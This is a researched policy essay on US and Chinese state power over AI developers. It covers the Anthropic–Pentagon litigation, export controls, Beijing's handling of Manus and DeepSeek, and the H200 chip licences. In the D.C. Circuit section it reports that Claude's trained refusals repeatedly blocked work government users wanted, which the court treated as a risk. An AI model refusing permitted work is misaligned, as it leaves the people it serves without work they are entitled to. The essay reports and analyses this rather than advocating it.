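On 26 March, Lin, sitting in San Francisco, suspended the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

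In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Congress had written the 2010 law against adversaries who secretly sabotage military systems, and a supplier that openly insists on its terms was not one. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin also struck down eight other agencies' orders to stop using Claude, MeriTalk reported.

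She still left the Pentagon free to choose any supplier, so long as it followed the ordinary rules. Anthropic lost its broadest claim, that the president's order exceeded his constitutional and legal powers, because the company had not clearly shown which limit he had crossed.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and those refusals had more than once blocked work that government users wanted done. The majority said it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic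 A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority also found that the department had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation.

The judges disagreed partly because they focused on different stages of a model's life. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not. Katsas was more concerned with what Anthropic might build into a model before delivering it, which is reasonable because a developer decides in training what its model will refuse. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, and that the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the problem.

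Thayer (2026) made the government's case in more general terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether an important system will work. But nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse something. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that Anthropic, in its 13 October request for a rehearing, said the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor.

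The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, Anthropic cannot supply the Pentagon, and contractors cannot use Claude in their Pentagon work. Other agencies may buy Claude, and contractors may use it in their other work.

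### Other suppliers

The Pentagon did not need Anthropic to give in, because Anthropic's competitors were willing to take over the work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance, which sounds close to Anthropic's own demands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Both men had an interest in how the two companies' terms compared. The difference probably lies in who decides what the limits mean. A developer that accepts "all lawful uses" relies on the law and the department's reading of it, while Anthropic wanted its own prohibitions in the contract even where the law allowed more.

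Michael said that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were replacing Claude on classified networks. But some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

A government that can switch suppliers gets much of what it wants without directing anyone, and its bargaining power grows as the suppliers compete harder. That helps a president get a particular service but would not help him slow AI development, because the developers who ignored him would gain on the one who agreed.

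On safety, the White House has relied on voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described this as an agreement to "self-police". Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. According to MeriTalk, 29 September was also the deadline for removing Anthropic's software from military networks.

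Like the accord, Aschenbrenner's forecast involves companies cooperating without a legal order. But he expected them to pool their researchers and computers under government leadership, while the accord's signatories remain competitors and decide for themselves what to build.

### Eighteen days in June

The government intervened most effectively through the Commerce Department, not through military contracts. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

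Officials apparently feared that users could get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and that the one demonstration it had seen involved minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. S&P Global reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, when questioned in Congress, said the government had made its own assessment of the risk. Outsiders cannot tell who was right, because neither the evidence nor the assessment is public.

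The legal method, an "is-informed" letter, was familiar from the chip controls. In such a letter, the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something. According to Just Security, the department has sent these letters fairly often to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying the method to a model that people use over the internet was new, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules cover this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog objected that access to a model may not count as an export or a release of technology.

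The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, so no court had to rule on them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had accepted security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

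Anthropic had risked billions of dollars in revenue rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, but when the Commerce Department issued its order, the company obeyed the same evening while saying that the order was a mistake. Anthropic evidently considers itself free to refuse a customer's demand, but follows a legal order and may contest it later. This supports the premise that developers will comply, at least when the order is to switch something off.

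### Exclusion, suspension and control

These events support two readings. Those who doubt that Washington has latent control over developers can point out that the government never made Anthropic do what it had refused to do. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not use it. A district judge blocked most of the penalties within four weeks, and the most dangerous penalty had no legal basis even by the government's own account. If officials could not get two sentences removed from a contract, they would probably struggle to merge three competing laboratories.

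Defenders of latent control can answer that the government had little reason to try harder. It had other suppliers, and nobody in Washington thought the country's survival depended on Claude. Even so, officials used existing laws to shut a leading developer out of defence work and take its best models offline within hours. In an emergency, they would have more public support, judges would be more reluctant to interfere, and Congress could grant any powers they lacked.

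The D.C. Circuit cited an active military conflict when it refused to suspend the designation, so the government may already have benefited from some wartime deference. The steel case shows that war does not guarantee such deference. Judges might still defer much further in a crisis about AI itself, and the events of 2026 do not rule this out.

The government can act faster than courts can rule. Lin's injunction came nearly four weeks after the directives of 27 February, and the June controls ended after 18 days without any ruling. If the decisive phase of an AI race lasted a few weeks, courts might not rule until it was over. New legislation could also come too late, leaving officials to act under existing laws.

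Those laws are much better for stopping a product than for running a laboratory. A developer can obey an order to cut off access by changing a few settings, and officials can easily check that it has. Training a model for a purpose the developer's researchers oppose would take months of willing, skilled work. Officials would have to recognise when that work was slow or poor, but Michael's memorandum suggests the Pentagon did not fully understand how the models on its own systems worked.

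An order to pause training is harder to classify. Developers might obey it as quickly as Anthropic obeyed the June letter, since it is also an order to stop, but none of the tools used in 2026 clearly covers it. Export controls restrict what foreigners receive, and an American company that trains a model with American staff in an American data centre exports nothing. The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a company that keeps training, but most of the company's customers are elsewhere. The Defense Production Act might allow the president to redirect chips to government work, which would leave fewer for private training. But to control the general distribution of chips in the civilian market, he would have to find that they were scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not meet its needs otherwise.

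A president who wanted a longer pause than the developers would tolerate, as in the hypothetical negotiation with Beijing, could ask the companies to accept it, ask Congress for a law, or rely on a strained reading of an existing statute and hope the pause ended before a judge ruled on that reading. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask which of these he planned to use.

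## How far Beijing can direct Chinese developers

Many people who doubt that a US president could make OpenAI stop training assume that Xi Jinping could make DeepSeek stop. They have good reason to, because a Chinese company has little hope of persuading a court to suspend an order from the party leadership, and Chinese executives rarely refuse a minister in public. But for China to act as a unified bloc, officials must also be able to *steer* developers, meaning get them to do difficult work they would not have chosen, and do it well.

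### The instruments

The Communist Party's most direct presence in a company is its *party committee*. The party constitution calls for a party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and China's Company Law requires companies to let it operate. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before managers make them. In a private company, it has the lighter formal duties of checking that the company follows the law and party policy, and organising the party members on the staff. The committee's secretary is often one of the company's managers, so the committee is probably better at passing on information than at overruling a founder.

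A *special management share*, usually called a golden share, gives the state a say in a company's board decisions. A state fund buys about 1 percent of a subsidiary and receives far more rights than a stake that size normally carries. In April 2021 an investor linked to the Cyberspace Administration took such a stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, along with one of three board seats. TikTok has said that Chinese law required this for a news licence. The best-known golden shares are in companies that carry news, video or social media, so the state seems to use them mainly to influence what people read and watch. A state director would at least hear about a developer's training plans, but that falls short of the power to set them.

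Under Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, organisations and citizens must support intelligence work and keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence services ask for their help. An officer could presumably use these articles to demand users' conversations or the parameters of an unreleased model, and the secrecy rule would probably keep outsiders from hearing of it. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, thinks foreign commentators overstate the law's importance, partly because officials could put pressure on a company without it. Either way, the law helps officials obtain what a company already has rather than direct what it builds next.

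*Military-civil fusion* is a policy for helping the armed forces draw on civilian technology and research. Xi made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and a party commission under him has coordinated it since 2017. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, describes it as an unfinished attempt to break down barriers between private companies and a closed defence industry. The paper disputes the claim, often made by American officials, that the policy puts every Chinese company at the army's disposal. Much of the policy works through contracts and subsidies, which a company may want for its own reasons.

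*Model registration* is the instrument AI developers deal with most often. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to register it with the Cyberspace Administration. The company first tests the model itself. A 2024 technical standard sets a minimum of 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with political content. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on one list. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of those on a second list, which keeps developers from passing by making the model refuse everything. The regulator's local office examines the application and sends it to the national office, which had approved 302 services by the end of 2024.

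Officials can delay a public launch indefinitely by withholding registration. But the rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a far more capable one and use it in-house without registering it. A model of an AI race is mostly about this stage, before public release.

### The crackdown of 2020–2022

In November 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, was preparing to raise about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale up to then. Ma had criticised China's financial regulators in a speech on 24 October. The regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed officials, reported that Xi personally stopped it. Ant agreed to restructure under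 the central bank's supervision, and Ma gave up control of the company in January 2023.

Other agencies soon acted too, and they announced most of their actions publicly. The antitrust authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms, and Alibaba accepted the penalty. In July 2021 the government told companies that tutored schoolchildren in core subjects to become non-profits, which destroyed most of their business.

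The ride-hailing company Didi shows what can happen when a company ignores official advice. According to the Wall Street Journal, the Cyberspace Administration had suggested that Didi postpone its New York listing but had not forbidden it. Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021. Within days the regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. A year later Didi left the New York exchange and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. Other founders will have noticed, and an official's suggestion probably carries more weight now than in 2021.

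The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang offers an explanation for the timing and force of the crackdown in *High Wire* (2024). The top leaders have great authority but depend on the agencies below them for information. While the leaders favour growth, an agency gains little by confronting a successful company, so problems accumulate. Once the leaders signal displeasure, no agency wants to look lax, and several act at once. Together they do more damage than anyone planned, investors pull out, and the leaders call for restraint. They did so in the spring of 2022, when the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, promised to support the platform companies.

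If Zhang is right, the leadership has real power over companies but finds it hard to use in moderation. A bloc model that assumes steady direction from the top would not predict the years of neglect or the overreaction. It would also fail to predict that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, all targets of the crackdown, would become leading AI developers.

Zhang expected officials to treat AI more gently. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* she pointed out that the Chinese state also invests in the industry, supplies it and buys from it. The changes to the 2023 chatbot rules fit her expectation. The April draft required developers to guarantee the accuracy of their training data and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. After companies and academics commented, the July version required only effective measures to improve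 the data and dropped the three-month deadline, but it kept the controls on political content.

### Manus

The clearest example of Beijing's control over an AI company is Manus, which had already tried to leave China. Manus makes an *agent*, a program that carries out tasks with many steps, such as market research or coding. Its Chinese founders developed it through a company called Butterfly Effect, then moved the headquarters to Singapore and reduced their staff in China. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion and promised that no Chinese ownership would remain.

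China's Ministry of Commerce announced an assessment of Meta's $2 billion deal to acquire the AI startup Manus on 8 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). In March, officials reportedly barred Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving the country (Thubron, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion Manus deal over national security concerns*). On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told all parties to withdraw. Its short statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

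According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), the legal basis is a set of rules in force since 2021. They let officials review a foreign investment that gives a foreigner control of a business in a sensitive field, and material influence over its staff or technology can count as control. The review has three stages of 15, 30 and 60 working days, and officials can extend the last. If they prohibit a completed deal, they can make the parties undo it. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of its kind in Chinese AI. He infers that officials worried about losing technology, data and engineers, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules.

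Meta replied that the transaction complied with the law, but unwound it anyway. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. On 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, to comply with regulations "in specific parts of the world", according to its blog, quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). The order and the separation are well documented, but reports of travel bans on the founders rely on unnamed sources.

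This was a remarkable use of power, because neither the buyer nor the company it bought had its headquarters in China. It probably helped that the founders were within reach of the Chinese police and that Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. Singapore did not object. Its minister Chee Hong Tat said that a company's home government decides whether it may relocate, as China Economic Review reported in *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

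Still, the decision came four months after Meta announced the purchase. By then Meta had called the two teams "deeply integrated", according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and an order cannot make Meta's engineers forget what they learned in the meantime. The commission prevented the sale, but it gave Manus no new task and left the company to plan its own products.

### Keeping people and technology at home

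Manus gave officials one reason to watch other companies' staff more closely, but the travel limits began earlier. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports. That month, authorities also advised, but did not order, leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States. In 2026, officials began requiring selected people at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, to get approval before any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report. They select people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. In September they extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which also draws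 on Bloomberg.

All of this comes from unnamed sources. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer Bloomberg's questions, and nobody outside the government knows how many people are on the list. However, the reports agree with each other, and state-owned companies have long kept their executives' passports. If the reports are accurate, the government can make it hard for engineers to take jobs abroad, but it cannot make them work harder in China. Bloomberg also warned that ambitious people may leave earlier in their careers, before anyone thinks of restricting them.

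On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce publicly proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the controls would cover the core technology of models that are trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information, and that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Models trained on the most sensitive national data could not be exported at all, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

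The draft export controls have wide exceptions. Foreign customers may keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and paid interfaces for software developers. Already published technology is exempt, and companies can export technology for open-source development once they register it, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in July officials discussed a harsher policy with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that might have restricted foreign access to the most advanced models altogether. It is unknown whether the companies persuaded officials to drop that policy, but the draft protects their foreign business.

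A temporary registration rule took effect the same day, before the public consultation had produced any comments. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week, an account affiliated with state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing. The companies lose little for now, but the ministry gains advance notice of what they plan to send abroad and a legal basis for refusing it later.

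### Chips

Officials have tried hardest to steer developers away from American chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Journalists citing unnamed sources then reported that officials had privately told Chinese buyers to avoid the H20 and, in September, to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia's chief executive broadly supported these reports when he said that the company's share of China's market for advanced chips had fallen to zero.

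Beijing also restricted purchases of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The American government allowed its sale to selected Chinese companies, but Chinese officials required approval for each purchase. Nvidia was left with about 500,000 of the chips in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. Beijing held back the chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, even though Chinese developers were short of computing power.

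Replacing the missing chips was harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train the successor to its R1 model on Huawei's chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for *inference*, the running of a finished model. The report relied on unnamed sources, but this split between training and inference became common. DeepSeek's V4, from April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Most Chinese companies still train on Nvidia chips, according to Goel.

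The government then partly relented. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for training, with self-sufficiency still the aim. By late August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. American licences let each company buy up to 100,000, but most of those chips must stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In September the industry ministry reportedly asked companies about their plans for another Nvidia chip, but Reuters could not verify the report (*China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips*,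 2026).

Beijing can stop chips at the border, but it cannot make Huawei's chips train models as well as Nvidia's do. The policy has still had some effect. Chinese chipmakers now hold 41 percent of the domestic AI chip market, according to figures from the research company IDC cited in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Government steering worked where the technical obstacles were modest but delayed developers where they were greater. As Huawei's chips improve, the government will have more to offer developers in return for obedience.

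### Who decides what DeepSeek works on

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned nearly 90 percent of it until 2026. That year it took outside money for the first time, in a funding round of more than $7.4 billion, about $3 billion of which came from Liang himself. Most other investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages and leave it there for five years, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. China's national AI investment fund had at one point planned to lead the round, but it ended up with a stake of about $150 million, or roughly 0.3 percent of a company worth over $50 billion.

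The state fund was also the only outside investor that invested directly and kept its voting rights, The Decoder reported. Its votes can hardly outweigh Liang's, but officials evidently did not accept the same terms as Tencent. Some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. The state's share of DeepSeek is probably growing, but its investment alone has not yet displaced the founder.

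The mix of private and state funding varies among Chinese developers. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, raised much of the company's early money from Alibaba and other private investors, while Zhipu has taken a good deal from local state funds. Alvin Graylin, who worked for decades in the Chinese technology industry, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that commercial pressure explains most of what these companies do. MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad. Alibaba publishes its models to attract cloud customers and DeepSeek does so to attract researchers, so China's open-weight strategy began as separate decisions by companies. Graylin adds that neither the US nor the Chinese government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met the premier, Li Qiang, that month and attended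 a meeting with Xi Jinping in February.

Graylin also concedes that the state can direct these companies when it sees critical interests at stake. But it first has to know what they are doing, and an episode in September 2026 suggests that it often does not. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' live conversations to Claude and used its answers as training data. The Information reported in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* that the Cyberspace Administration began investigating after the accusation. The Standard reported in *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* that the agency sent officials to interview executives at both companies, fearing that military, police and corporate secrets had reached the United States.

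Anthropic competes with both companies, and the investigation is known only from unnamed sources. But if the accusation is true, two of China's most celebrated developers sent sensitive Chinese data to an American competitor because it improved their models. The regulator apparently had to learn this from the competitor, as one would expect from Zhang's account of leaders who have authority but lack information.

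Chinese leaders could order a pause in training more easily than an American president could. Developers would be foolish to defy the order openly, but they would be more tempted to evade it quietly. A company could describe a new training run as routine maintenance or rent chips abroad, and officials might take months to find out.

### Does the party want AGI?

Even complete control over developers would not make China a second racer if its leaders did not want to win the race to AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that they did not. They wrote that most influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, that the top leaders had not made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports a similar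 view from a Chinese academic, who said that large companies pursued AGI but that the idea was not driving party policy. This adds little, because it is one unnamed person's view at second hand.

Chinese documents are better evidence of Beijing's priorities. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance and a strong orientation towards applications. The State Council's "AI+" guideline of August 2025 set a target for smart devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected AGI to decide the AI race within a few years would have little reason to set targets for the spread of ordinary products in 2030.

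Other documents suggest the opposite. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many subjects. The Politburo used it five months after the release of ChatGPT and could have meant either. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is stronger evidence of state interest in AGI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has urged the government to give AGI the priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

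William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think Western analysts look for AGI in the wrong place. Their study of Wuhan's AI industry (2025) describes state-supported work on systems that learn by acting in factories and cities, which they call an alternative path to AGI. On this reading, a programme to spread AI through industry could also be a way to pursue AGI. The study shows that officials support such research, but not that they expect to beat the United States to a decisive breakthrough, which most race models assume.

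The companies' aims are clearer. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors in 2026 that he remained committed to AGI. The state fund invested anyway, so the government may be financing a race to AGI without having decided to enter one.

The leaders may also have changed their minds since 2025. Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials because of its skill at cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports, and Beijing eased its chip restrictions within months. But it allowed in only small batches and kept protecting Huawei's market, which is the best evidence of how much the leaders now care about the frontier. Leaders who believed AGI was near and decisive would have let developers buy every H200 on offer, unless they distrusted the chips. The limited easing makes more sense if they expect the competition to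 last many years.

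## Whether each government acts as one

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both rationed Nvidia's H200 chip. American officials decided which Chinese companies could buy it, and Chinese officials decided which of those companies could import it. The American side is unusually well documented because a scandal in November led one cabinet member to criticise another's department on television and a congressional committee to publish the licensing records.

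### The H200 licences

Until December 2025, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China faced a *presumption of denial*, meaning that officials would refuse unless they had a special reason to agree. On 8 December, President Trump announced that he would allow the sales in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Nvidia's newer designs remained off limits. Officials had apparently concluded that controlled sales of an older chip would slow China's efforts to make its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

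Four days later John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask for the evidence. The progress of Huawei's chips had reportedly impressed Trump. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar replied that Huawei made this progress with a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next one would probably be worse. Trump and Moolenaar both wanted the United States to stay ahead, but they disagreed about whether selling chips would help.

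The Commerce Department turned the president's announcement into a rule within six weeks. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application on its merits if the seller meets a list of conditions. The sales must not delay chip deliveries to American customers, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The bureau, which runs Commerce's export controls, decides applications with "reviewing agencies" from other departments.

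By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 chips across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The figure covers Nvidia's H200s and a comparable chip from its American competitor AMD. It is about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had asked to sell.

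Four of the buyers are now on the Pentagon's list of companies that it accuses of helping China's military. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, compared the licences with the dates on which the companies joined that list:

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of its request | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | All | January 2025 |
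| Alibaba | 75,000 | About 8 percent | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | All | June 2026 |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | All | June 2026 |

Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls under President Biden, called it "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on this list. That figure is correct for today's list, but when Commerce approved the sales, only Tencent was on it, with 17 percent of the chips. The Pentagon had added the other three companies in February but then withdrew the update. Even so, Commerce licensed 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent after the Pentagon had accused it of helping China's military.

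An approval only permits a sale. Nobody had delivered an H200 under the new policy by May, and in July the bureau's head, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Chinese officials had also held up purchases. Nvidia's H200 sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the three months to October, about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue. In November the company stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those Commerce had approved.

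### "Commerce has the pen"

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. It rents out their computing power, partly to Chinese companies. American authorities suspect that it also diverted chips into China, which would break the export rules. Megaspeed denies this unproven allegation and says that inspections found no violations.

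The Commerce Department can put foreign companies on its Entity List. American suppliers then need a licence to ship to them, which officials normally refuse. On 13 November 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had for months wanted Megaspeed put on the list. "Commerce has the pen," he said, "and you will have to ask them about their internal processes" (Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)).

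Bessent spoke out just after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspects of working for China. China calls the suspicion groundless, and Huang denies having shared sensitive information with her. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November.

Under the regulations, Commerce should not have been able to block the others. The decision belongs to a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, "where appropriate", the Treasury. Commerce chairs it, but a majority can add a company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the five votes. Whether the committee ever voted on Megaspeed is not public.

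Winning a committee vote might not have been enough to get a company listed. In 2025 the committee approved the listing of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but by June 2026 none of them had appeared on the published list. According to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*, the administration was trying to avoid tension with Beijing. Commerce added no one to the list between October 2025 and November 2026. A listing has no effect until it is published, so whoever controls publication can block a majority decision.

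Commerce did not immediately respond to Bessent's criticism. On 17 November it issued a joint statement with the Justice Department, which had taken over the criminal investigation. According to the statement, as summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), investigators opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the following month. Someone familiar with the investigation told the Associated Press that Nvidia had not interfered with it. Nvidia said that its H200 shipments were legal and that it had set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls.

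On 23 November the Commerce Department finally blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent Megaspeed money. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips and that it would challenge the decision, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The department had licensed 75,000 chips for Alibaba earlier in the year.

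It's hard to tell how much the delay mattered. If Nvidia followed its own "no sell" list, it stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months before the government acted, but Megaspeed could still have bought through others, and it kept the chips it already had. The effect of the listing is also disputed. McGuire argued that Commerce had left out a provision it normally uses to cover chips made abroad, while Tom's Hardware, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, thought that other rules already covered the most advanced ones.

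The departments in this dispute did not divide consistently into those that wanted to restrict China and one that wanted to trade with it. In October 2025 Bessent had announced that the administration would suspend a rule extending the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (2025). A week after his attack on Commerce, he said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. An analyst who modelled a hawkish Treasury and a dovish Commerce instead of a unified United States would also have made mistakes.

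### Congress and the states

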